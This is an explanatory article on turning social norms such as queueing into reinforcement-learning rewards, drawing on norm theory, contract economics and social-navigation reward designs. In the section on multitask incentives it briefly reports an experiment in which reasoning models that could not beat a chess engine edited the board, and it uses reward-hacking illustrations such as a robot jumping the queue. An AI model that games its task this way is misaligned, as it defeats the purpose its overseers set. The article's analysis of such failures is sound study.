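# Specifying Social Norm Compliance as a Reward in Reinforcement Learning

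## Rewards, norms and sanctions

Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. After each step the agent receives a number, its reward, and training teaches it to maximise the long-run total. Specifying social norm compliance as a reward means choosing these numbers so that an agent that maximises their total also follows the informal rules of the people around it, such as waiting one's turn or not standing too close. The topic draws on computer science for the theory of learning, and on philosophy and social science for most of what is known about norms.

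### A robot that fetches coffee

*A Social Robot that Stands in Line* (Nakauchi and Simmons, 2000) describes a robot that could fetch a cup of coffee from a café counter with people waiting ahead of it. Nakauchi and Simmons measured how much personal space people leave when they line up, and used those measurements to give the robot a model of a queue so that it could recognise one by stereo vision. Suppose a newer robot has no such model and has to learn what to do from reward.

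The robot's state at any moment includes where it and the customers are standing and whether it is holding a cup. It picks an action, such as moving one step, standing still or placing an order. The café then changes, through both the robot's action and what the customers do, and the robot receives a new state and a new reward. The robot's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. In most modern systems the policy is a trained neural network, which may assign probabilities to several actions instead of choosing one.

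This set-up is called a Markov decision process. It consists of the possible states, the actions available in each, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and the reward for each transition. "Markov" means that the state must contain everything about the past that matters for the future. In a café, for example, a snapshot of where people are standing does not show who arrived first, so if the order of arrival matters, the state has to include it.

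The total reward from some moment onward is the return. Designers usually count a reward less the later it comes, by means of a discount factor γ between 0 and 1: each further step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ. An agent with γ near 0 cares about little except its next reward, while γ = 1 weighs all steps alike, which is safe for a task that is sure to end. Training looks for the policy π with the highest expected return,

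$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[R_1+\gamma R_2+\gamma^2 R_3+\cdots\right]$$

where R₁ is the reward after the first step, R₂ the reward after the second, and so on. The symbol 𝔼 with the subscript π stands for the average over everything that might happen while the agent follows π.

The robot receives a reward of +10 when it gets the coffee and −0.1 for every step, and the discount factor γ is 1. Walking straight to the counter, past everyone in the queue, takes 10 steps, so the return is 10 − 1 = 9. Joining the back of the queue takes 40 steps, most of them spent standing still, so the return is 10 − 4 = 6. Discounting widens the gap. With γ = 0.99, the returns are about 8.2 for walking straight to the counter and 3.4 for queuing.

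The robot can find the shorter route on its own. In Q-learning, a common training method, the agent keeps an estimate of the return it can expect from each action in each state. It tries actions, partly at random, and after each one moves the estimate for that action a little towards the reward it received plus the discounted best estimate for the state it has reached. Over many coffee runs, the estimates for pushing forward rise above those for standing still, and the robot jumps the queue.

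Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a doctoral thesis on norm-following agents, compares a robot that will do anything for a reward to Pinocchio without Jiminy Cricket. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, trained agents on the score of the arcade game Pac-Man, in which eating a ghost at the right moment earns 200 points. They then checked the agents against a rule that forbids eating ghosts. The agents had learned to earn the reward well, but the reward did not include the rule, and they ate between 3.6 and 3.7 of a possible four ghosts per game.

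### What makes queueing a norm

When the robot walks to the front of the line, it breaks a social norm, which is a group's shared standard of permitted and forbidden conduct that members uphold by the way they react. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) defines a norm more exactly as an instruction to do or not do a type of action in a given context, provided that enough people in the community follow the instruction and demand that others follow it too. In the paper's example of a coffee counter, getting in line is a norm because people expect it of each other, while taking milk is a widespread preference because many people do it but nobody demands it of anyone else.

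The second condition also distinguishes norms from regularities. In *The Grammar of Society*, Bicchieri gives the example of brushing one's teeth in the morning, which nearly everyone does and would keep doing even if the neighbours stopped. On Bicchieri's account, people follow a social norm because they expect enough others to follow it and believe that others think they ought to. Without those expectations, they stop. If the customers in a café start crowding round the counter, someone who would happily have queued has little reason to stay at the back. Observing what people do is therefore not enough to identify a norm. A robot that copied whatever most customers did would copy habits that aren't norms, such as taking milk, as well as queuing.

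Laws differ from social norms mainly in how people make and enforce them. Laws are written down and backed by formal sanctions. Responses to breaking a social norm, as Bicchieri describes them, range from gossip to open censure or ostracism, and sometimes there is no response. A legislature can amend a law, whereas the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) reports an argument that social norms are hard to govern with because nobody has a simple way to change them on purpose. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes moral rules, by contrast, as rules people follow out of inner conviction, whatever others do. Moral rules and social norms are not sharply separated, since some social norms become part of people's values and breaking them brings real guilt.

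Bicchieri also distinguishes conventions from social norms. A convention, such as a signalling system, solves a coordination problem because nobody gains by deviating once everyone else follows it. Social norms often run against narrow self-interest. People need them where interests conflict but everyone could still do better by cooperating, as in a queue. Any one customer would get coffee sooner by walking to the front, but if they all did so, most would be worse off. A norm like queueing is needed only because someone can gain by breaking it, and a reward for speed gives the robot that same incentive. The conflict between the robot's reward and the norm is therefore not just a result of the figures 9 and 6.

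### Sanctions

A sanction is any reaction that marks conduct as approved or disapproved, from a frown to a fine. Scholars disagree about whether sanctions belong in the definition of a norm. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* includes them, using the expectation of sanctions to distinguish norms from conventions. Malle and colleagues leave them out because a community might never have needed sanctions to maintain a norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes a third account to Brennan, Eriksson, Goodin and Southwood, in which the distinctive feature of norms is accountability, meaning that norms put people in a position to praise and blame each other.

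The dispute matters in practice for learning agents. If a norm can exist without sanctions, an agent that learns norms only from sanctions will miss some of them altogether. For example, if nobody in a café ever complains about queue-jumping, the reason may be that everybody queues.

When sanctions do come, they carry little information. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether language models can pick up a group's norms, lists the usual ones: silence, avoidance, displays of disapproval, withdrawal of cooperation, and exclusion. Online communities also remove or ignore a contribution more often than they explain what was wrong with it. A customer who glares at the robot may object to its place in line, its speed, the noise of its motors, or robots in cafés generally.

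The robot also could not fill the gap by working out which actions do harm. Wynn and colleagues stress that norms are dense, meaning that a group classes almost every behaviour as acceptable or unacceptable, and that many norms are arbitrary. Dress codes and greeting rituals do not directly affect anyone's welfare, but people still enforce them vigorously.

### Obligations, exceptions and repairs

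Norms come in several logical kinds. An obligation requires something, and a prohibition amounts to an obligation not to do something. A permission often works as an exception that lifts an obligation or prohibition that would otherwise apply. Most norms are also conditional, meaning they bind only in certain circumstances. When Malle and colleagues asked people what one ought to do in everyday scenes such as a boardroom or a jogging path, 95% of the norms they collected were specific to the scene.

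Neufeld and colleagues wrote norms of these kinds for Pac-Man, and each has a counterpart in the café.

| Kind of norm | Pac-Man | Café |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Eat no ghosts | Do not step in front of someone who is waiting |
| Permission as an exception | Pac-Man may eat blue ghosts | You may go ahead of someone who waves you on |
| Obligation with a trigger and a deadline | From the start of the game, eat a ghost before the score reaches 100 | If there is a queue, join the back of it before you order |
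| Contrary-to-duty obligation | After eating a ghost, give up a turn | If you have jumped the queue, apologise and go to the back |

Norms also vary in strength. English terms for this range from "frowned upon" to "forbidden", and in preliminary work Malle and colleagues found that people largely agree on their order. Anyone who wants to represent norms as numbers still has to decide how far apart to place the terms.

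In Alcaraz's terms, a norm is activated when its condition holds and defeated when an exception applies. An agent violates an obligation only if the obligation is activated, no exception defeats it, and the agent fails to do what it requires. The robot can therefore reach the counter with zero violations because it waited its turn, because the café was empty, or because a customer waved it ahead.

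Before anyone can count violations, someone has to define what the words in the norm refer to. Deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with norms, does this with constitutive norms, which state that one thing counts as another. In Alcaraz's example, taking an item from a shop and leaving without paying counts as stealing, unless the person is the manager. In the café, standing within a metre of the last person and facing the counter might count as being in the queue, unless that last person is only reading the menu. A constitutive norm like this has to turn the positions and distances from the robot's cameras into "in the queue" or "not in the queue".

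Contrary-to-duty obligations, which are easy to forget, state what someone ought to do after violating a duty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives the examples of apologising to a friend you have hurt and paying the fine for late library books. These obligations are needed because most people neglect their duties now and then, and what they do next matters.

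Logicians have found it hard to formalise duties that apply when another duty is broken. Roderick Chisholm was among the first to raise the puzzle, in 1963. In a version presented by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, you ought to keep a promise; if you keep it, you ought not to apologise; if you break it, you ought to apologise; and you break it. These four statements can all be true together, yet in standard deontic logic they imply both a duty to apologise and a duty not to.

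A reward can go wrong in a similar place. Suppose the robot loses a fixed number of points when it cuts in. It can't recover those points afterwards, and going to the back and waiting would take perhaps another 40 steps, which would lose it 4 more points and earn nothing extra. Under this reward, a robot that has already jumped the queue does best to order its coffee. If the designer wants it to apologize and go to the back, they have to assign separate values to those actions.

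### Adding a norm reward

The +10 for the coffee and the 0.1 penalty per step make up the robot's task reward, the part of its reward for getting the job done. The obvious fix is to add a norm reward, which rewards complying with the norm or penalizes violating it. The café is an easy case in theory, since any penalty above 3 for cutting in gives queueing the higher total reward.

Researchers disagree about what the reward should be based on and who should supply it. For a robot in a café queue, it could be based on the distance the robot keeps from the person in front, a formal definition of when someone has broken the norm, the judgments of people who watch the robot at work, or the looks it gets from others in the queue. Alcaraz points out that an agent's user, its manufacturer and law enforcement may each see the same situation differently. In a café, the owner and regular customers may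 also have their own views.

The deepest disagreement is over whether a reward can specify norm compliance at all. When norm compliance and task performance are added together, an agent can trade one for the other, so a large enough gain in speed can outweigh a little queue-jumping. Alcaraz accepts such trade-offs in ethical decision-making, where compromise between values is normal, but objects to them for norms, arguing that compliance is an obligation rather than a negotiable preference.

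## Why efficiency is easier to reward than norm compliance

A designer can reward the coffee robot for speed with a clock and a penalty of 0.1 per step. Rewarding it for queueing requires a way to tell queueing from not queueing in every café the robot will visit, for as long as it is in use. Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020) write in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots* that rewards for pursuing a goal efficiently are often easy to measure, for example in time or energy saved, and have a fixed meaning, while rewards for complying with a norm are symbolic, often underspecified, and liable to change.

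### What a clock can measure

Measuring time takes no judgement, since a clock gives the same count whoever reads it. The length of a trip is the sum of the lengths of its steps, so the designer can penalize the robot after each step for the time it took, without knowing how the trip will end. The penalties will add up to exactly the quantity the designer cares about. A second will also be the same length next year as it is today. Malle and colleagues make the same point about energy when they say that what it means to save one kilowatt-hour is knowable and does not change.

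Norm compliance brings much less feedback than efficiency. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* points out that nobody gets praised for standing in line, because the norm has made compliance normal. A robot that waits its turn for 40 steps receives 40 time penalties and no signal that it is behaving well. The other customers would give it feedback only if it cut in line.

The designer could encourage compliance by rewarding the robot for each step it spends in the queue. But if that reward were 0.2, the robot would gain 0.1 per step after the time penalty, and its best strategy would be to let everyone else go ahead of it indefinitely. Malle and colleagues advise against rewarding mere compliance for a related reason. At any moment there are countless prohibitions that an agent is not violating, and if it were rewarded for each of them, its total reward would grow without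 limit. They would penalize violations instead, which requires someone to identify them.

### Deciding what counts as a queue

The labelling function identifies social concepts, such as "in the queue", in the robot's camera data. A norm reward can only be as accurate as these labels. Suppose a customer near the front leaves her bag on the floor and crosses the room for a napkin. If the labelling function no longer labels her as in the queue, the robot can take her place without being penalised.

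Better vision solves only part of this problem. In 2019, *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* concluded that machines could not yet recognise the relations that make up a social context, such as who is doing what in which role. Machine vision has improved a great deal since then, but even a perfect record of where everyone stood would not show whether someone who stepped outside to take a phone call has kept their place in line. The customers decide that among themselves, and those in the café next door may decide differently.

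Norms also attach value to the way someone does a thing, even when the result is the same. Malle and colleagues give the example of delivering information politely or bluntly. A reward for delivering the information would be the same either way. The results arguably do differ, because people are happier when a robot is polite to them, but to reward that difference the designer would have to include people's psychological states in the robot's state and tune the reward to them. Both are hard, and a person who follows a norm of politeness needs to do neither.

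### Cases the norm leaves open

The rule "join the back of the queue" is usually clear enough, but it is less clear what the robot should do when a wheelchair user cannot fit between the tables where the line has formed, when the fire alarm goes off, or when two half-formed lines lead to one till. The designer can write an exception for each case they think of, but each exception adds concepts that need labels, and there will still be cases nobody anticipated.

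The designer cannot simply reuse a list from somewhere else either. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* reports that 95% of the norms people named were specific to one context, but that figure covers only what people ought to do. In the 2020 paper, Malle and colleagues also studied prohibitions. They showed each of 80 people pictures of four everyday scenes from a set of eight, and gave them up to a minute per picture to type what one is supposed to do there or what one is not allowed to do. They took the ten most common answers of each kind for each scene. Of the 80 prescriptions, 70 (87.5%) appeared in only one scene, compared with 37 (46%) of the 80 prohibitions.

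A designer can therefore reuse many prohibitions across settings, but has to work out what the robot should do in almost every new one. The eight scenes were very different, ranging from a library to a cave, and a café and a bakery would probably have more in common.

One response is to include every relevant circumstance in the robot's state and assign a reward to each combination. Guo, Wang and colleagues, in *Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents*, describe two difficulties with this: developers have to specify the exact reward for complying with or violating every norm, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of circumstances. Adding *m* circumstances that can each take *w* values multiplies the number of states by *w* to the power *m*. If each of ten customers may be queueing, reading the menu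 or waiting for a drink, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, not counting the robot's possible positions. A neural network does not have to visit them all, since it generalises from similar states, but the designer still needs the reward to be right in states that nobody has examined.

Lawyers and economists know this problem from contracts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare a reward function that fails to capture what people value with a contract that fails to specify the intended behaviour in every contingency. *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020), in a summary of their argument, calls the ideal a complete contingent contract, but attempts to write one end up complex and strange. Contracts between people are usually incomplete, and perhaps have to be. They still work because the people who sign them share a background of law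 and custom that supplies the missing terms, so an employer who sends an assistant out for coffee does not need to tell them to wait in the queue.

People rely heavily on social norms to fill the gaps in a contract. A robot that maximises its reward has no such background, so it will give up anything the designer leaves out of the reward for the smallest gain in speed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore propose research on AI that can fill these gaps as people do. The missing background is especially awkward for norm rewards, because a designer who is trying to write the queueing norm into the reward cannot count on the robot to know that norm already.

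### Norms that change

Suppose the café starts taking orders by phone app and asks customers to wait at their tables. Standing in line at the counter used to be good manners, but now it blocks people collecting their drinks. The time penalty needs no adjustment, but the norm reward now penalises the right conduct. Malle and colleagues call rewards for norm compliance nonstationary, meaning the same act can earn approval at one time and disapproval at another. They add that the agent must adapt to such changes without its set of states growing too large to compute with.

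The change may be gradual. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* notes that people sometimes keep demanding that others follow a norm after compliance has declined. For some months, half the customers might order by app while the regulars still glare at anyone who does not line up. A reward based on what customers do would then conflict with one based on what they object to.

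### Paying for the part that can be measured

Because the norm is much harder to measure than speed, a designer might reward speed and hope that the robot also follows the norm. Managers have long made this mistake with people. Kerr (1995), in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, an update of a 1975 article, describes an insurance company that wanted its staff to pay surgical claims accurately. It measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Customers complained when they received too little but often kept quiet when they received too much, so new employees soon learned the informal rule "When in doubt, pay it out!" A café owner who judged the robot by complaints would have a similar problem, because the robot could do well by pushing in front of people who are too shy to object.

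Kerr thinks that simple numerical standards may work in the highly predictable parts of an organisation, but that elsewhere people are likely to pursue the standard at the expense of the goal. An empty café is a highly predictable setting for the robot, and a reward for speed alone works well there.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, put a version of this problem into mathematics. In one of their examples, a homeowner hires a contractor who divides attention between two things. The amount *t*₁ goes to courtesy and care, which nobody can measure, and *t*₂ goes to finishing on time, which the homeowner can measure. The contractor's personal cost depends only on the total, *t*₁ + *t*₂, and the wage is

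$$w=\alpha x+\beta$$

where *x* is measured performance, β is a fixed payment and α is the rate of the bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that a job done with no care at all is worth nothing to the homeowner, however promptly the contractor finishes.

If α is above zero, each hour moved from care to punctuality raises the contractor's wage and takes no extra effort. The contractor therefore spends all the time on punctuality, and the job is worthless. If α is zero, the contractor gains nothing from either kind of effort and is willing to divide the time as the homeowner asks. The best contract of this form is therefore a fixed wage, even if the contractor does not mind risk.

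The café robot has the same incentive. A penalty of 5 for pushing in is enough to make it queue, because the time saved is worth only 3 points. If the owner doubles the time penalty to 0.2, the time saved is worth 6 points and a penalty of 5 is no longer enough, even though the norm hasn't changed.

*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) applies both Kerr's argument and the multitask argument to current AI agents. In the paper's model, an agent gives fixed weights to its task and to a rule of conduct. As long as the task's weight is positive, raising the task's value eventually makes the agent choose the task almost every time, even in situations where people never reward that choice. One of the paper's examples of the conflict is an experiment in which reasoning models that failed to beat a chess engine by playing normally sometimes edited the board.

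The economists' remedy of a fixed wage does not transfer to robots. It works in the model because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do some work without a bonus, and may even enjoy it. But if a reinforcement learning agent gets the same reward whatever it does, all policies score equally over the same number of steps, and training has no basis for preferring one. Their suggestion that employers restrict what workers do, instead of paying them more for what they neglect, carries over better. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that employers rely heavily on such restrictions where performance is hard to assess. For the robot, this would mean removing the option of pushing in, though the designer would still have to define pushing in.

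### Conduct that no state-based reward can express

Even if the designer knows exactly which conduct is acceptable, there may be no reward that expresses it. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) studies the standard kind of reward, which depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. In one of the paper's definitions, a task is a set of acceptable policies. A reward expresses the task if all the acceptable policies earn the same expected return and every other policy earns less. The paper proves that for some tasks no such reward exists.

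Their smallest interesting example has two states and two actions, and can easily be adapted to the café. Suppose the custom is to tip once per visit, either when ordering or when collecting the drink, because never tipping looks mean and tipping twice looks like showing off. The robot's state shows whether it is ordering or collecting, but not whether it has already tipped. Let the reward be *a* for tipping and *b* for not tipping when it orders, and *c* for tipping and *d* for not tipping when it collects.

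| Policy | Return | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Tip only when ordering | a + d | Yes |
| Tip only when collecting | b + c | Yes |
| Tip both times | a + c | No |
| Never tip | b + d | No |

The two acceptable returns add up to *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*, and so do the two unacceptable ones. Therefore, no choice of values can give both acceptable policies higher returns than both unacceptable ones. Discounting does not help, since it shrinks *c* and *d* by the same factor.

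The designer could reward the robot for tipping when it orders and for not tipping when it collects. The robot would then behave acceptably, so the theorem does not show that good conduct is impossible. But a tip on collection would count as a mistake under this reward, and a robot that found the tip jar missing when it ordered would have no reason to tip when it collected instead.

The designer could also add a record of earlier tips to the state, and some systems use automata to give the agent this memory. Memory requires much more computation when a norm depends on a lot of history. Six people can arrive at a café in 720 different orders, and a robot that has to respect the order of arrival needs to tell them apart. Malle and colleagues warn that building everyone's past actions into the state would quickly lead to a computational explosion. Abel and colleagues give a similar reason for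 excluding history-based rewards from their study. A reward for speed avoids this problem because the penalty for the next step doesn't depend on the time already spent.

Abel and colleagues tested how common inexpressible tasks are by generating random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, some sets had no suitable reward. The share with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. This is discouraging for norms, which often permit several quite different ways of behaving, but because the sets were random, the experiment cannot show how often real norms lack a suitable reward. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) goes beyond counterexamples by giving the exact conditions under which a Markovian reward can express certain classes of task, including multi-objective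 and risk-sensitive tasks.

Abel and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for a single environment with a known, finite set of states. It finds a suitable reward if one exists and otherwise reports that none does. However, a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. A company that sells the same robot to a hundred cafés may therefore need more than one reward function, even if every café has the same norm.

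### Efficiency rewards go wrong too

Designers also make mistakes when they reward efficiency. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and examined ten of them in detail. For nine of those ten, the paper could compare the return for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with the return for a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash the higher return.

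If a car earns 1 point for covering the whole route and loses 0.2 for a collision, crashing halfway earns 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, while staying parked earns nothing. Knox and colleagues calculated how rarely a car would have to crash for driving to earn more than staying parked under each of nine reward functions. None of the nine required safer driving than their rough estimate for a drunk driver aged 16 or 17. Even under the strictest, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as that would earn more by driving than by staying parked. One of the nine was for a racing video game and should not have to meet the standards of real roads, but the other eight should.

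Even progress towards a destination is hard to define. An obvious measure is the share of the route the car has covered. By that measure, a taxi that always drops its passengers off halfway does as well on average as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off, although Knox and colleagues strongly prefer the second.

Efficiency also depends on context, and its value changes. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still found too little attention to reward design in autonomous driving, and noted that the task varies with region, weather and type of road. A kilowatt-hour is always the same amount of energy, but the price of electricity changes, and Knox and colleagues point out that the weight on fuel costs may have to change with it.

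Efficiency and norm compliance differ only in degree, but the difference is large. A car's sensors can detect a collision, and practically everyone would rather leave a car parked than crash it, so a designer can find the flaw in the reward with a simple calculation and raise the collision penalty. Knox and colleagues acknowledge the worry, however, that a large penalty early in training may teach a car never to move.

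The same check works for clear cases of a norm. Most people would prefer a robot that queues to one that pushes in, and a designer can test whether the reward ranks the two the same way. When Malle and colleagues showed people a scene and a list of possible prescriptions, they almost unanimously recognised the ones that belonged to that scene. The check fails when the norm doesn't settle the case. If customers disagree about which of two half-formed lines the robot should have joined, the designer has no agreed ranking to compare with the reward.

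Combining a norm with other goals is harder too. Knox and colleagues tried to define "obeying the law" as part of a driving reward and judged this perhaps even harder than defining progress. The penalties for breaking the law include fines, time lost in dealing with police and courts, and sometimes prison, with no obvious way to convert one into another. They suggest expressing everything in money, which they found easier than expected for some outcomes. For example, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. The queueing norm lacks the written text and list of penalties that laws provide as a starting point, and no government department publishes a monetary value for pushing in.

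Researchers have responded to these difficulties in five main ways. Some reward measurable stand-ins for the norm, such as the distance a robot keeps from people. Others write the norm as a logical rule and penalise the agent whenever it breaks the rule. Many prefer to learn the reward from people's behaviour or their judgements of the agent's behaviour. Others want the agent to infer the norm from how a community reacts to conduct, including its sanctions. Some argue that a reward can only make breaking a norm something the agent weighs against other gains, so compliance has to come from something other than a larger penalty.

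## Rewarding measurable stand-ins for a norm

An engineer can get a robot to behave mostly politely in a corridor without defining politeness. If most people feel crowded when a robot comes within half a metre of them, the engineer can penalise it for coming that close, using a laser scanner to measure distance very reliably. The penalty will sometimes be wrong, because friends stand closer and some strangers want more room. The engineer accepts these errors as long as distance tracks the norm closely enough for the robot to behave well.

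### Keeping to the right

Chen, Everett and colleagues (2017) made an early case for this approach in *Socially Aware Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, arguing that it is hard to specify what a robot should do among pedestrians but easy to specify what it should not do. How people turn to avoid each other varies from person to person and even from trip to trip, so a reward fitted to recorded paths may not suit a new building. But people can easily tell whether a robot's behaviour is acceptable.

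Two people who meet head-on can both keep right or both keep left, and either way takes the same time. Chen and colleagues trained some simulated agents only to reach their goals quickly without hitting or crowding each other. In tests with two agents, they passed on the right 90% of the time, as people in North America tend to, but unlike people there, they usually overtook on the right as well.

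To teach the North American rule, Chen and colleagues added a fixed penalty whenever the nearest other agent was in one of these positions, as seen by an agent facing its goal:

- Passing: someone is coming the other way, 1 to 4 metres ahead and up to 2 metres to the right.
- Overtaking: someone slower is going the same way, up to 3 metres ahead and up to 1 metre to the left.
- Crossing: someone within 2 metres is walking across from the left.

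An agent that veers left loses points until it has passed the oncoming people on its right. If it veers right, they are on its left and it loses nothing. Both routes take equally long, so even a small penalty is enough to make the agent veer right, and the penalty regions don't have to be exact. When Chen and colleagues shrank the regions by 30%, training took 1,250 episodes instead of 700, but the agents' final behavior changed little. Mirroring the regions produced agents that kept left.

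In two-agent tests, the agents trained on the right-hand rule followed it in 98% of passes, 85% of crossings and 83% of overtakings. With four agents, the figures fell to 88%, 71% and 70%. Following the rule often meant a longer path, and Chen and colleagues reported about 20% more delay. They also sent a robot through a building at walking pace, among students and tourists who were not part of the experiment. On ten trips averaging more than 50 metres, about ten people a minute came within 2 metres of the robot, and the safety driver never had to intervene.

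Keeping right is an unusually easy case, however. In Bicchieri's terms it is closer to a convention than to a social norm, since nobody gains much by walking on the left when everyone else walks on the right, so the penalty only has to break a tie. In the café, pushing in saves the robot 3 points, so the penalty has to exceed that. The designer also has to define the regions more carefully. If the forbidden area beside the queue is too wide, the robot will lose points for walking past the line to collect a drink.

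### Distance, speed and giving way

According to the survey *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* (2025), every system it covers rewards the robot for arriving and penalises it for collisions and for coming uncomfortably close to people. Only some also penalise it for moving against the flow of pedestrians or cutting between people who are interacting.

*End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (2026) follows the common pattern. *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (Vaglio, Garulli et al., 2026) adds a reward for stopping when someone is in front of the robot. *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling* (Soualhi, Saraydaryan and Matignon, 2026) replaces the single distance limit with a penalty that rises gradually as the robot approaches a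 person. Proxemics is Edward T. Hall's theory of how people manage the space between them.

| Design | Main task terms | Terms concerning people |
|---|---|---|
| *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* | +1 for the goal; −0.05 for hitting an obstacle; weights of 0.03 on progress and 0.0075 on turning smoothly | −0.5 for hitting a person; up to −0.025 per step for being within 0.2 m |
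| Vaglio and colleagues | −0.02 per step; −30 for hitting an obstacle; −9 for running out of time; rewards for progress and for reaching the goal | −50 for driving into a person ahead; −3.5 for other contact with a person; weights of 0.15 on keeping 0.5 m away and 0.1 on giving way |
| Soualhi and colleagues | +10 for the goal; +1 per metre of progress | −10 for a collision; 15 times any fall in the closeness cost, or minus 15 times any rise |

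The two designs penalize the same events very differently. The penalty for hitting a person is ten times the penalty for hitting an obstacle in the first design, but less than twice as large in the second. The first design penalizes coming close to people only lightly. A robot that passes 10 centimetres from someone loses 0.0125 points per quarter-second step, so in a full second at that distance it loses a twentieth of the reward for arriving.

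Vaglio and colleagues' reward for giving way happens to suit a queue. A robot standing 0.75 metres behind the last customer earns 0.05 per step for having stopped and loses 0.02 for the time, so it gains 0.03 per step by waiting. It would gain just as much behind someone who is only reading the menu. If it stayed there for all 500 steps of an episode, it would collect 15 points (without discounting) and lose 9 for running out of time, a net gain of 6. Only the rewards for heading towards the goal and reaching it give the robot a reason to move on. These seem to have been large enough, since Vaglio and colleagues' best policy ran out of time in only 0.7% of test episodes.

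Soualhi and colleagues build their closeness cost from four overlapping bell curves around each person, for intimate, personal, social and public distance. The curves peak at 0, 0.45, 1 and 2.6 metres, with weights of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. Because the reward depends on changes in this cost, the robot loses reward as it approaches someone and regains it as it moves away. The regained reward comes later, so discounting makes it slightly smaller than the loss. With their discount factor of 0.99, a robot that lingers near people loses about 15 × (1 − 0.99) = 0.15 times the closeness cost per step.

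They compared this term with two earlier ones and with no social term, keeping the rest of the reward the same. In a simulated corridor with one of two navigation methods, the robot spent 10.9% of its time within 0.45 metres of someone when it had no social term, and 5.5% when it had the new one. Its average closest approach rose from 0.16 to 0.67 metres, and it reached its goal slightly more often, though its trips took about 8% longer.

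Speed can also serve as a stand-in. In *SINRL* (2025), the robot loses points for each nearby simulated pedestrian whose speed differs from its own, and more if it enters their personal space. This would work rather well in the café, because the robot would lose points for each stationary customer if it drove past the line, but none for speed if it stood still behind them.

### Weighing other people's rewards

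Distance and speed fit particular norms. A more general stand-in is the weight that the robot gives to other people's interests compared with its own. Psychologists call this weight social value orientation and express it as an angle θ. *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation* (2022) uses it to train a vehicle that meets a pedestrian, with the reward

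$$R=r_{\text{self}}\cos\theta+r_{\text{other}}\sin\theta$$

At 0° the agent considers only its own reward, and at 90° only the other's. Suppose five customers are waiting in the café and the robot delays each by ten steps if it pushes in. At 0.1 points per step, they lose 5 points in total. Pushing in is then worth 9 to the robot and −5 to the others, while queueing is worth 6 to the robot and 0 to the others.

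| Angle | Pushing in | Queueing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 9 × 0.97 − 5 × 0.26 ≈ 7.4 | 6 × 0.97 ≈ 5.8 | Push in |
| 45° | 9 × 0.71 − 5 × 0.71 ≈ 2.8 | 6 × 0.71 ≈ 4.2 | Queue |

The robot starts to queue at about 31°. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) classifies angles between 22.45° and 57.15° as cooperative, and those between −12.04° and 22.45° as individualist, on a standard test in which people make six choices about dividing resources with someone else. A robot classed as cooperative might therefore either queue or push in. The result also depends on how the designer combines the customers' losses. If *r*-other is their average loss instead of the total, it is only 1 point, and the robot pushes in at any angle below about 72°.

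*Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2022) reports that traffic does best when automated vehicles use an angle between the two extremes, so more concern for others is not always better. *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020) instead uses the angle as a target, and penalises an agent in proportion to how far the actual division of rewards departs from it.

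Considerate agents can also do better for themselves. In *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima* (2025), ten simulated cars learned routes through a real road network. Adding a penalty for the delay they caused shortened the trip for six of the ten and lowered the average trip time for all traffic. Queuing can also benefit most customers, since most of them lose if everyone pushes in.

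But the formula needs a figure for other people's reward. *SocialDriveGen* (2025) objects that drivers usually cannot observe where other drivers are trying to go, and that a single angle cannot distinguish a selfish driver from a reckless one who cares little even about themselves. Similarly, the café robot cannot see which customers are in a hurry.

Concern for others is also different from following norms. *Human Centricity and Norm Awareness in Cognitive Systems* (Tzeng, 2023) simulated societies with a rule that agents must wear masks. Compliance rose with concern for others, but it was still only 70.25% among prosocial agents, compared with 65.10% among selfish agents and 54.08% among competitive agents, who wanted others to do badly. For an arbitrary norm such as a dress code, the angle would make no difference unless the designer counted other people's disapproval as a loss to them.

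### A pedestrian and a car at a crossing

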